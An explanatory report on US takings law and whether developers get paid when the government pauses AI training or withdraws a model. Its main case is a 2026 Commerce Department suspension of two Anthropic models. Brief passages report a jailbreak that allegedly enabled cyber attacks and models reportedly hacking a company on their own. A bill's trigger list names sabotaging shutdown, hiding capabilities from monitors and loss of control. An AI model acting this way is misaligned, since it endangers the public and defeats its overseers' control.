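# Compensation for Emergency Government Pauses of AI Training

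## What is an emergency pause of AI training, and who bears its cost now?

An emergency pause of AI training is a government order that makes a developer temporarily stop building a model because officials fear serious harm if the work continues. The term *pause order* also covers a binding order to temporarily withdraw a finished model. Either order costs the developer money. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for some of the losses it imposes on property owners, but not others. No federal agency has yet publicly ordered a developer to stop a training run. The nearest case came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off access to two of its newest models. As far as the public record shows, the company and its customers bore the whole cost.

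### What a pause order interrupts

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. As the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. Thousands of chips process a huge body of text and other data in small batches. After each batch, the software measures the error in the model's predictions and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This cycle repeats for weeks or months. Shorter runs then turn the raw model into a usable assistant, and these also change the weights and count as training.

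Chips in a large cluster break down often, so engineers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights and the other values that the training software needs to continue. After a breakdown, they load the last checkpoint and resume training. A government-ordered pause therefore destroys almost none of the model if the developer has time to save, and even a sudden stop loses only the work since the last checkpoint. The main expense is the delay, during which chips sit idle or move to less valuable work, staff wait, and competitors who are under no order keep training.

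How much work stops depends on what the order covers. If it covers only the training run, the developer can use the chips for other experiments or to serve paying customers. An order against any use of the chips would stop those activities too. Many developers rent their computing power, as Anthropic does from Amazon, and may owe rent on machines they cannot use while the machines' owner loses nothing. An order to withdraw a finished model cuts off customers and revenue but doesn't affect the next model's training. In all these cases the developer still has the model's weights. Only an order to delete them would destroy the product itself.

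### Payment the Constitution requires and payment Congress promises

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use but requires it to pay "just compensation." The government normally has to pay when it seizes property, occupies it or forces the owner to let others in, which is called a physical taking. A restriction on how owners use their property can also count as a taking if it is severe enough, and is then called a regulatory taking. For most regulatory takings claims, courts apply the Penn Central test, which weighs the economic impact on the owner, the expectations on which the owner invested, and the character of the government's action. If a taking ends, it is a temporary taking, and the government pays only for the period it lasted. The Supreme Court's leading decisions on restrictions that end, First English (1987) and Tahoe-Sierra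 (2002), both concerned land, not software or computing. Owners generally bring takings claims against the United States in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act.

Congress can also promise payment where the Constitution requires none. It decides who qualifies, which losses count and the maximum payment, and it can revise or withdraw the promise for future orders. Congress cannot repeal the constitutional right to compensation, but an owner relying on that right must persuade a court that a taking happened. If a pause order is not a taking and no statute promises payment, the developer bears the loss.

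### The Fable 5 order

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the government cited national security and ordered the company to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and that Mythos 5 was the same underlying model for a small group of cyberdefenders, infrastructure providers and researchers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

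Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks the department relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Those regulations cover technology as well as physical goods. Under their "deemed-export" rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country, which would explain why the order reached Anthropic's own staff. The bureau can send a single company an "is informed"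 letter that imposes a license requirement at once, without the public notice and comment required for a new rule. It had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter that later ended the episode supports this reading. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that in it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a license to export the models.

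It is less clear whether the regulations go that far. Rozenshtein argues that model weights fit them best, since weights are the technology itself, but customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights. A control on weights alone would therefore have barred almost no one except foreign employees. Export controls also have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to cover it, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not. The government could argue that some of the model's outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. But to justify a ban on all foreign use that way, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters were failing to stop those outputs.

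The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the threat was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. In his account, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and repair its flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. The Atlantic Council notes that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders took a similar view in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders could do little to check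 its account.

The government and Anthropic settled the matter by negotiation. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. In return, by Lutnick's account, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organizations. The Atlantic Council objects that because officials and the company negotiated in private, the next developer has no guidance on how to avoid or end an order.

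The order stopped a deployed model, and Anthropic described no restrictions on training. It may have slowed research slightly, since Anthropic's foreign staff could not use the two models. A developer whose training run stops loses time on a product that has no customers yet, so its loss is harder to price than that of a developer whose product goes offline. The Fable 5 episode is therefore good evidence of how fast an agency can act and how little process it needs, but weaker evidence of what a paused run would cost.

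### The Legion suit

Anthropic did not go to court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion is American, but the order covered the Canadians on its software team, who work from Canada. In its complaint, Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other statutes (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*). Thubron reports that Anthropic had by then restored Fable 5 with nationality checks and that the Canadians remained locked out, but HSF Kramer and the Atlantic Council both date the model's return to after the controls ended.

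Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would also seek an injunction against enforcement. The reports of the case mention no claim for money. Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company could not win back competitive ground after a suspension. This language fits the remedy it wanted, because a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction has to show harm that a later payment could not repair. A plaintiff seeking compensation would argue nearly the opposite, that the loss can be measured in money and the government should pay it.

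No judge ruled on any of this. Sawicki reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process." Her firm, Spencer Fane, published the remark in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

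The way both disputes ended helps explain why the question of payment has not reached a court. A developer whose main product is offline wants it back within days, and would have to sue the same agency that can restore it. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation. That is sound advice for a company with a model to restore, but if every developer follows it, the courts will never decide who should bear the cost.

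### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress has passed no law that provides for pause orders, and both Rozenshtein and the Atlantic Council want it to pass one. Members have introduced two main proposals. A bipartisan group introduced the first, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the group cited an episode in which OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own.

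A draft dated 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), shows the mechanism in detail. It applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The system itself must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside controlled testing. Four events qualify:

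- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

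The Secretary could then order action proportionate to the incident, such as stopping the system from answering queries, ending users' access or shutting it down. The company would have to preserve the weights, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The request would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company would have 60 days from the order to seek review in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

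The draft has no compensation clause and sets no expiry date for orders. An order would last until the Secretary lifted it or a court set it aside, whereas the Atlantic Council recommends that emergency orders lapse after thirty days unless officials renew them on new evidence. The draft protects the weights by requiring that they be preserved, but it does not provide payment for the time they sit unused.

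The listed actions all concern systems that people are already using, so the bill is closer to the Fable 5 order than to a training pause. But an order "may include" these actions, which leaves the list open, so a Secretary might claim power to stop further training of the model that caused the incident. It would be much harder to apply the definitions to a training run for an entirely new model that the company had not yet offered to anyone.

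### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The second proposal does cover training. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced its companion, H.R. 10538, a day later. According to The Standard, the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustained 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would reach that threshold in about twelve days. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy ones they had not yet released.

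The pause would therefore last until a specified event occurs, with no fixed end date. A new cabinet department needs money from Congress and a Senate-confirmed Secretary before it can start writing rules, so a "temporary" stop could plausibly last a year or more. The pause would also apply to every developer above the threshold at once, whether or not its systems had caused any trouble. That spreads the competitive harm evenly within the United States, though developers abroad could keep training.

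Alongside the pause, the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, roughly meaning AI that surpasses people across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the new agency would supervise the destruction of any such system, so a developer that already had one would lose its weights.

The published descriptions of the bill mention money only as a penalty. The sponsors promise a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the rules and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Companies could also forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A developer that stopped training when told to would not face forfeiture, but neither the sponsors' summary nor the accounts in The Standard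 and Tom's Guide mention any payment to it. The one-page summary may have left out a payment clause, but reporters would be unlikely to overlook a promise to pay the largest AI companies for lost time.

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The official record lists the AI Kill Switch Act only as introduced. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was still in committee in both chambers in November 2026. It was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and President Trump has resisted broader oversight of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The November elections improved its prospects somewhat. The incoming Democratic majority looked eager to regulate the industry, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, who backs the bill, called for a pause on the first day of the new Congress, according to Wilkins (2026),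 in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Wilkins adds that it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will support the bill. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

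## When must the government pay for a restriction that later ends?

Neither bill in Congress promises payment, so a developer under a pause order would have to rely on the Takings Clause. Courts decide separately whether a temporary restriction was a taking and what the government owes if it was. A ban that officials impose as a temporary measure is not automatically a taking, so the owner usually has to prove one from the facts of the case. If the owner wins, the government must pay for the whole period of the taking, even if it has already lifted the ban.

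### The Penn Central test

For several decades the Supreme Court held that a regulation protecting public health or safety was not a taking. That began to change in 1922 with Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon. Pennsylvania had banned coal mining that might make houses sink, which left the owners of some underground coal with almost nothing of value. The Court struck down the law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a regulation becomes a taking if it "goes too far," but did not say how far that was, and the Court has mostly avoided set formulas since.

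The closest thing to a formula comes from Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City (1978). *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, describes the case as a landmark. Penn Central wanted to build a 53-story office building on top of Grand Central Terminal. The city refused permission under its historic landmarks law, and the company claimed compensation.

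The Court weighed the three factors that now make up the Penn Central test. The first is economic impact, which courts judge by comparing what the owner lost with what it kept. The second is the owner's "investment-backed expectations", meaning the uses it could reasonably have counted on when it invested. The third is the character of the government's action. A physical invasion is more likely to be a taking than a public program that adjusts economic benefits and burdens for the common good.

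Penn Central lost. It could still earn a reasonable return from the station, its offices and its shops, and the city let landmark owners transfer their unused building rights to other sites. The company had lost the use of the space above the terminal, but the Court considered the "parcel as a whole," here the entire city tax block, rather than treating that space as a separate property. This choice matters in takings cases because counting more property reduces the share that a restriction removes.

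The test has no rule for how to weigh the three factors or how large a loss must be, so owners find it hard to predict the result. An owner who brings no evidence of its own losses is likely to fail.

### The Lucas rule for a total loss

The Court made an exception for the most extreme regulations in Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two residential lots. The trial court found that a state law passed two years later had made them worthless, and it ordered the state to pay him about $1.2 million. The Supreme Court held that a regulation that leaves land with no economically beneficial use is automatically a taking, so courts do not balance the owner's loss against the public benefit. The government can still avoid payment if the limit was already part of the owner's title, for example because existing state law would have treated the forbidden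 use as a nuisance.

The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that the *Lucas* rule would not cover an owner whose land had lost 95 percent of its value. That owner would have to rely on the *Penn Central* test. Lucas's lots had lost their value under a law with no end date, so *Lucas* did not settle whether a government must pay when it bans all use of land for a limited time.

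### First English and the flooded camp

Five years before *Lucas*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided what the government owes when a taking ends, in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles* (1987). The church owned Lutherglen, a 21-acre campground in a canyon in the Angeles National Forest, and ran it as a retreat and a recreation area for disabled children. In July 1977, a forest fire burned about 3,860 acres upstream, leaving little vegetation to slow the rain. The following February, a storm dropped eleven inches of rain in two days, and the creek overflowed and destroyed the camp's buildings. The California Court of Appeal recorded in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1989) that the flood drowned ten people. Nobody died at Lutherglen, because a children's camp planned for that week had not gone ahead.

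In January 1979 the county banned all building and rebuilding in the flood zone while it studied permanent rules. About a month later the church sued for damages, claiming the ban denied it all use of Lutherglen.

The California courts rejected that request without deciding whether the ban was a taking. Under Agins v. Tiburon, a 1979 decision of the state's highest court, an owner first had to get a court to declare a regulation excessive. The government then owed compensation only if it chose to keep the regulation. If it repealed the regulation instead, it owed nothing, even if the owner had lost the use of the land for years.

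The US Supreme Court rejected this approach by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the Takings Clause is meant to secure payment when an otherwise proper interference with property amounts to a taking, not to prevent the interference. Repealing a regulation ends the interference but does not give back the use the owner has already lost. After a court finds a taking, the government may amend the regulation, withdraw it or buy the property, but it must still pay fair value for the time the taking lasted. Justice William Brennan had proposed the same rule in a 1981 dissent, with payment running from when the regulation first became a taking until the government rescinded or changed it.

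Early headlines exaggerated the ruling. The Los Angeles Times headline was *In L.A. Case, Justices Order Payment for New Land Use Curbs*, but the article reported that the justices had sent the dispute back to the state courts to decide whether the church had lost all use of its land. In *Temporary Damages for a Regulatory "Taking"*, a bulletin on local government law, Green (1987) called the decision "little more than a squib," though newspapers had treated it as a blockbuster. He was right that the Court had settled only the remedy. But the remedy mattered because governments could no longer count on trying out a severe restriction and dropping it without paying compensation if they lost in court.

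The justices assumed that the church was describing a real taking because the California courts had done the same. They left open whether the ban really removed all use of the land, and whether the county's power to protect public safety would excuse it from paying. They also said that their ruling did not cover normal delays, such as the wait for a building permit or a zoning change, but they did not say when a delay stops being normal.

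### What happened to the church's claim

When the case returned to the California Court of Appeal, the church lost for two reasons, either of which would have been enough. First, the court found that the ban was a proper safety measure and had not removed all use of the land. The ban stopped only construction, and eight of the 21 acres lay outside the restricted zone. Campers could still pitch tents, cook meals and play games.

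The judges also held that an interim ban is not a temporary taking if its purpose, length and scope are reasonable, even if a permanent version would be a taking. The county's planners had reported after 22 months, and a somewhat milder permanent ordinance replaced the ban in August 1981, after 31 months. The judges thought that was fast enough, and that the county did not have to study Lutherglen before other dangerous sites or cut corners to finish sooner. The US Supreme Court declined to review this decision. The church's case had established that owners can recover payment for a temporary taking, but the church received nothing for the building ban.

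### Tahoe-Sierra and the 32-month freeze

The question First English left open reached the Supreme Court in 2002, in a case about Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada. The lake is exceptionally clear because it has few algae. Roofs and pavement increase the runoff that washes nutrients into the water, where they feed algae. The two states had created the Tahoe Regional Planning Agency to control development. In 1980 they ordered it to set environmental standards within eighteen months and adopt a new regional plan within a year after that.

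The agency decided it could not meet those deadlines. In August 1981 it froze most building on the land most likely to send runoff into the lake. When the plan was still not ready two years later, the agency imposed a stricter freeze that lasted until April 1984. Together the two freezes lasted 32 months. The people who sued included about 400 owners who had bought vacant lots mainly to build a family home at some point.

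The trial court found no taking under the Penn Central test, partly because owners around the lake waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, and because none of the owners had shown how much value their own land had lost. But it also found that the freeze had temporarily removed all economically viable use, and held that this was automatically a taking under Lucas. The land still had some market value during the moratoria, when the US Forest Service bought more than 450 lots in sensitive areas at average prices between about $19,000 and $41,000.

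On appeal, the owners dropped the Penn Central argument. They claimed instead that any regulation that temporarily removes all viable use is a taking from the moment the government enacts it, however long it lasts. Michael Berger, who had represented the church in First English, was among the lawyers who pressed for this rule. According to CP&DR, a California planning publication, he and other property-rights advocates feared that governments would otherwise impose one "temporary" ban after another. The agency's supporters replied that having to pay for every moratorium would cripple planning.

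The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the owners. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a moratorium is sometimes a taking, and that courts should use the Penn Central test to decide. The length of the ban is an important factor but does not decide the case alone.

### Why a court will not count a slice of time as a separate property

The owners asked the justices to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property, much like a 32-month lease. The freeze would then have taken all of it, and Lucas would apply. Stevens called this circular, because it uses the restriction to define the property that the restriction supposedly took. Any delay, even a two-week wait for a permit, would then be a total loss of the period it covered. He held that ownership extends over time as well as space and that a court must consider all of it. He argued that a temporary ban cannot make land worthless,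 because the land's value returns when the ban ends.

Suppose a piece of land would earn the same income every year forever, and buyers discount future income by 5 percent a year. A ban that stops all income for *T* years then removes a fraction 1 − 1.05<sup>−*T*</sup> of the land's value, which is about 5 percent for a one-year ban, 12 percent for 32 months and 25 percent for six years. If a court counted only the banned period, the loss would be 100 percent in every case.

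Stevens's claim that value returns is less convincing for property that wears out or goes out of date. If an asset could earn steady income for only three years, a 32-month ban starting on the first day would remove about 90 percent of its value. That would fall short of the total loss that Lucas requires, but the owner would have a far stronger Penn Central claim than a landowner would. Stevens had argued in his First English dissent that every regulation has a depth, a width and a length, and that repeal should be a sufficient cure unless a substantial restriction had lasted for a significant share of the property's useful life.

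### The Court's practical reasons

Stevens also worried that automatic payment, which the owners wanted, would make regulation "a luxury few governments could afford." Governments seize property rarely and obviously, but they regulate land constantly. The owners' rule would also cover ordinary permit delays. The owners offered to exempt those, arguing that a permit applicant who meets the requirements can expect to build, while an owner under a moratorium can only wait. Stevens replied that permit applicants are not guaranteed approval either, or a decision within a year. If only declared moratoria led to payment, an agency could avoid paying by leaving every application unanswered.

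He expected planners who had to pay for each month of study to rush their work or stop using moratoria. Owners would then hurry to build before a plan could take effect. He also thought it would be perverse to make an owner wait for the agency's decision before suing, as the Court's rules required, and then charge the agency for the time it took to decide. A ban across a whole region was less likely to single out a few people to bear a public burden, but that reassurance does not apply to an order aimed at one owner.

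An automatic rule would also have been hard to reconcile with Lucas. An owner who permanently lost 95 percent of a property's use would still have to go through the Penn Central test, while one who lost all use for a few weeks would win automatically. Stevens thought a change this large should come from legislatures.

Several of these arguments depend on an agency studying a problem and listening to the public, as the Tahoe agency did. They are less persuasive for a ban that officials impose overnight without studying the problem. The Court also limited its question to a moratorium during the preparation of a land-use plan. But its refusal to divide property by time does not depend on planning, so the government could rely on it to defend another kind of temporary ban.

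### The remark about one year

Stevens wrote that it "may well be true" that a moratorium lasting more than a year deserves "special skepticism." Owners can cite this sentence, but it is not a rule. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that supports property owners, had asked the Court to treat any moratorium longer than a year as an automatic taking. The majority refused because the trial judge had found 32 months reasonable for this plan. It left time limits to state legislatures, and several had already set them, ranging from six months in Colorado to three years in Michigan.

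A footnote compares the Tahoe freeze with the restriction in First English, which it says lasted more than six years. This appears to be a mistake, because the state court's dates for the interim ordinance and its replacement give a length of 31 months.

After the ruling, the Institute for Justice (2002) said that owners would find it harder to hold governments accountable for using procedural maneuvers to block construction. The majority opinion does not fully answer this concern, because the Court had not agreed to hear the owners' theory of "rolling moratoria," under which a series of short bans could amount to a taking.

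### The dissents

Rehnquist, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, thought the owners had lost the use of their land for about six years, not 32 months. California had sued to block the agency's 1984 plan, and a court order had stopped building until 1987. The order enforced the agency's own environmental standards, so Rehnquist considered the agency responsible for the whole period. The majority considered only the two moratoria, because the Court had not agreed to review the later years.

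He also doubted that courts could distinguish temporary bans from permanent ones. The "permanent" ban in Lucas had lasted less than two years, while the "temporary" one at Tahoe had lasted nearly six. He argued that, for the owner, a ban on all use is equivalent to a government lease of the land. The government must pay when it temporarily takes over premises, as it did for a commercial laundry it seized during the Second World War, according to Justia's *Just Compensation*.

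Rehnquist would still have required no compensation for ordinary permit delays, because owners have always held land subject to them. He left open whether short moratoria should be treated the same way. He used state laws to judge how long a normal moratorium lasts. California capped moratoria at two years, Oregon allowed 120 days with one six-month extension, and New Jersey allowed six months. The Tahoe freeze lasted far longer. Stevens replied that Rehnquist had given no reason to draw the line at six years instead of ten days or ten months. This reply is only partly fair, because the state laws do support a limit, though one closer to two years than six.

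In a separate dissent that Scalia joined, Thomas argued that the land's value after the ban should affect how much the government pays, but not whether it has taken anything. He called the majority's assurance that the value would eventually return "cold comfort" to owners who could not build. His approach would simplify most cases, because a court would only have to ask whether the owner had any productive use of the land during the ban. But unless judges added an exception for ordinary delays, short waits for a permit could produce many small claims.

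### How First English and Tahoe-Sierra fit together

The two rulings apply at different stages of a case. If a city bans all use of a vacant lot for eighteen months and then lifts the ban, the owner cannot rely on First English alone, because in that case the Court only assumed there had been a taking. Under Tahoe-Sierra, a court would apply the Penn Central test to the whole property, with the ban's length as one factor. The city would owe nothing unless the court found a taking, in which case First English would require payment for the eighteen months even though the ban had ended.

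Not all the justices who decided First English read it so narrowly. Rehnquist, who wrote that opinion, dissented in Tahoe-Sierra, and Stevens, who wrote the Tahoe-Sierra opinion, had dissented in First English. Thomas believed that First English had already rejected measuring a temporary loss against the property's whole life. That view has some support in Rehnquist's statement in First English that temporary takings that deny all use are "not different in kind" from permanent ones. But the Court had limited its holding to cases where a taking had already happened, and the Tahoe-Sierra majority's reading follows that wording.

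If a legislature bans all use of land permanently and repeals the law two years later, the owner may be able to claim automatic payment for those two years under Lucas and First English. If the legislature calls the ban temporary, the owner has to pass the Penn Central test, even if the ban lasts longer than two years. Officials therefore have a reason to describe a ban as temporary, and they can do so without setting an end date. The first Tahoe moratorium was to last until the agency finished its plan, much as the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would last until a new department had made its rules. The second was limited to 90 days, but the agency renewed it.

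### Arkansas Game and Fish and temporary flooding

Ten years after Tahoe-Sierra, in Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States (2012), the federal government asked for an automatic rule that temporary flooding can never be a taking. The case concerned 23,000 acres of hardwood forest that a state agency managed for hunting, wildlife and timber. The Army Corps of Engineers controlled a dam 115 miles upstream. From 1993 to 2000, at farmers' request, it released water more slowly in the autumn to give them longer to harvest. The water it had held back then kept the river high into the following spring and summer, when the trees were growing.

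After a trial, the Court of Federal Claims found that the river had reached six feet on about 91 days of the average growing season, up from 65 before the change. The waterlogged soil held less oxygen, which weakened the roots, and many of the trees died in a moderate drought in 1999 and 2000. The flooding destroyed or degraded more than 18 million board feet of timber, and the judge awarded $5.7 million for the timber and the cost of restoring the land. An appeals court reversed the award by two votes to one, holding that flooding could be a taking only if it was permanent or sure to recur.

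The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, with Justice Elena Kagan not taking part. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg held that temporary flooding is not automatically exempt from the Takings Clause. Courts should consider how long the flooding lasted, how severe the damage was, whether the government intended or could have foreseen it, and what the owner reasonably expected for the property. The government warned that every temporary flood might lead to a claim. Ginsburg answered that allowing claims does not mean many will succeed.

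The state agency had complained repeatedly while the flooding continued, which helped show that the damage was foreseeable. An owner facing a temporary restriction can therefore strengthen a later claim by warning officials early about specific harm. The trial judge also found that each flood left the trees less able to survive the next, so six years of flooding in a row did much more than six times the damage of one. Judging the harm only by the length of the flooding would have understated it.

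The ruling did not overturn Tahoe-Sierra, which Ginsburg cited in support. In both cases the Court rejected a rule that would have let the temporary nature of the government's action decide the outcome. Because the Arkansas case involved water that physically invaded land, while Tahoe-Sierra concerned limits on what owners could build, the ruling does not help an owner bring a regulation under the stricter rules for physical takings. The Court did not order payment in the Arkansas case. It sent the case back to the lower courts because the government still disputed several of the trial judge's findings, including that the Corps had caused the damage and could have foreseen it.

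### Decisions since 2012

The Congressional Research Service describes three later rulings that affect claims over temporary restrictions. One of them, Murr v. Wisconsin (2017), gave judges more guidance on how much land to count as the parcel as a whole. They should consider how state and local law treat the land, its physical characteristics and its prospective value, and choose a unit that matches reasonable expectations about the property. An owner might use this guidance to argue for a smaller unit, but the factors concern land and do not revive the idea of counting a period of time as a separate property.

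Knick v. Township of Scott (2019) lets owners bring takings claims against state and local governments in federal court without first seeking payment through state procedures. It makes little difference to a company under a federal order, which would normally sue in the Court of Federal Claims anyway.

In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court held that a rule letting union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was automatically a physical taking. An owner may therefore avoid the Penn Central test by showing that a temporary order forces it to let other people onto its property. If the government only bars the owner from using the property, the owner must still pass that test, unless the ban is permanent and leaves the property with no value.

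## Does an order to stop training take a developer's property?

An order that only stops a training run probably does not take the developer's property, at least while the pause is short. The developer keeps its chips, its weights and the rest of its business, so it would have to win under the Penn Central test. The government normally owes compensation automatically if officials take over property or force their way in, even briefly. In two Supreme Court cases about mines in the Second World War, the owner of a seized coal mine won compensation, but the owners of gold mines ordered to close did not.

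### The coal mine and the gold mines

On 1 May 1943, to avert a nationwide coal strike, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of the Interior to take possession of the affected mines and operate them. The government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine until 12 October. It required the mine's managers to agree to act as its agents, to fly the American flag and to post placards reading "United States Property!" In United States v. Pewee Coal Co. (1951), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the government had taken the mine.

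The justices disagreed about how much the government owed. Pewee had lost $36,128.96 during the seizure, but the lower court had awarded only $2,241.26, mainly for a wage increase that the War Labor Board had recommended, and the company did not appeal for the rest. Four justices reasoned that the government had become the proprietor, and that a proprietor collects the profits and bears the losses even if the old owner would have lost more. Justice Stanley Reed agreed with the award but thought the government should pay only for losses that its own acts had caused, because otherwise it would have to cover the losses of every failing railroad it ran in an emergency. The four dissenters would have awarded nothing because they thought Pewee had not shown that the seizure cost it anything. If officials seized a developer's cluster, the developer could therefore prove a taking easily but recover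 little without evidence of what the seizure had cost.

The War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, had closed the gold mines the previous October. The country was short of copper and other metals, and of skilled workers to mine them. The Board's Limitation Order L-208 gave gold-mine operators seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty days to stop everything except upkeep. It exempted small mines and let the others appeal for exceptional hardship. The Board revoked the order on 30 June 1945, after nearly 33 months. Six companies persuaded the Court of Claims that the order had been arbitrary and that the government owed them compensation. The government estimated that it might have to pay $30 million to $60 million.

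The companies then lost in the Supreme Court, in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Harold Burton, who had written the dissent in *Pewee*, wrote the majority opinion. He said the government had not occupied or used the mines and did not need the gold. The government wanted miners and machinery to move to more useful work, but it did not force anyone to move or sell. Burton gave no weight to the order's ban on mining itself, because a ban on using the machinery would also have closed the mines. He added that losing the most profitable use of a property does not necessarily entitle the owner to payment. He also relied on the war, saying that temporary economic restrictions were "insignificant" beside the lives and freedom that people lose in wartime without compensation.

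A pause order looks much more like L-208 than like the coal seizure. Officials would have no use for an unfinished model and would leave the developer in possession of everything it owned. The developer's best reply is that the gold-mine ruling depended on the war, and that a court should be less tolerant in peacetime. Showing that the pause had achieved nothing would help less. Few gold miners moved to the copper mines, and a Senate committee's report set out the case that the order's effect had been negligible, but Burton was satisfied that officials had considered the subject carefully and made "a reasoned decision."

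### When officials seize goods or enter

The same distinction between seizing and restricting applies to movable goods. A federal program to stabilize the raisin market let a committee demand part of each California grower's crop without payment: 47 percent in 2002–03 and 30 percent the next year. Marvin and Laura Horne refused to hand over any raisins and turned away the government's trucks. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

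In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal demand for part of raisin growers' crops was a physical taking. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government must pay when it takes "your car, just as when it takes your home." Growers kept a right to any proceeds left after the committee that sold the raisins had covered its costs, but the Court held that the demand was still a taking. In one of the two years at issue, growers received less than the cost of growing the crop, and in the other they received nothing.

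The Hornes conceded that the government could have banned the sale of raisins without automatically owing them anything. Roberts accepted that a limit on production might cost a grower as much as a seizure, but he held that the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends." If officials ordered a developer to leave 47 percent of its chips idle, a court would judge its claim under the Penn Central test. If they instead ordered it to give 47 percent of its computing time to a federal laboratory, the developer could argue that it is in the Hornes' position, even if both orders cost it the same.

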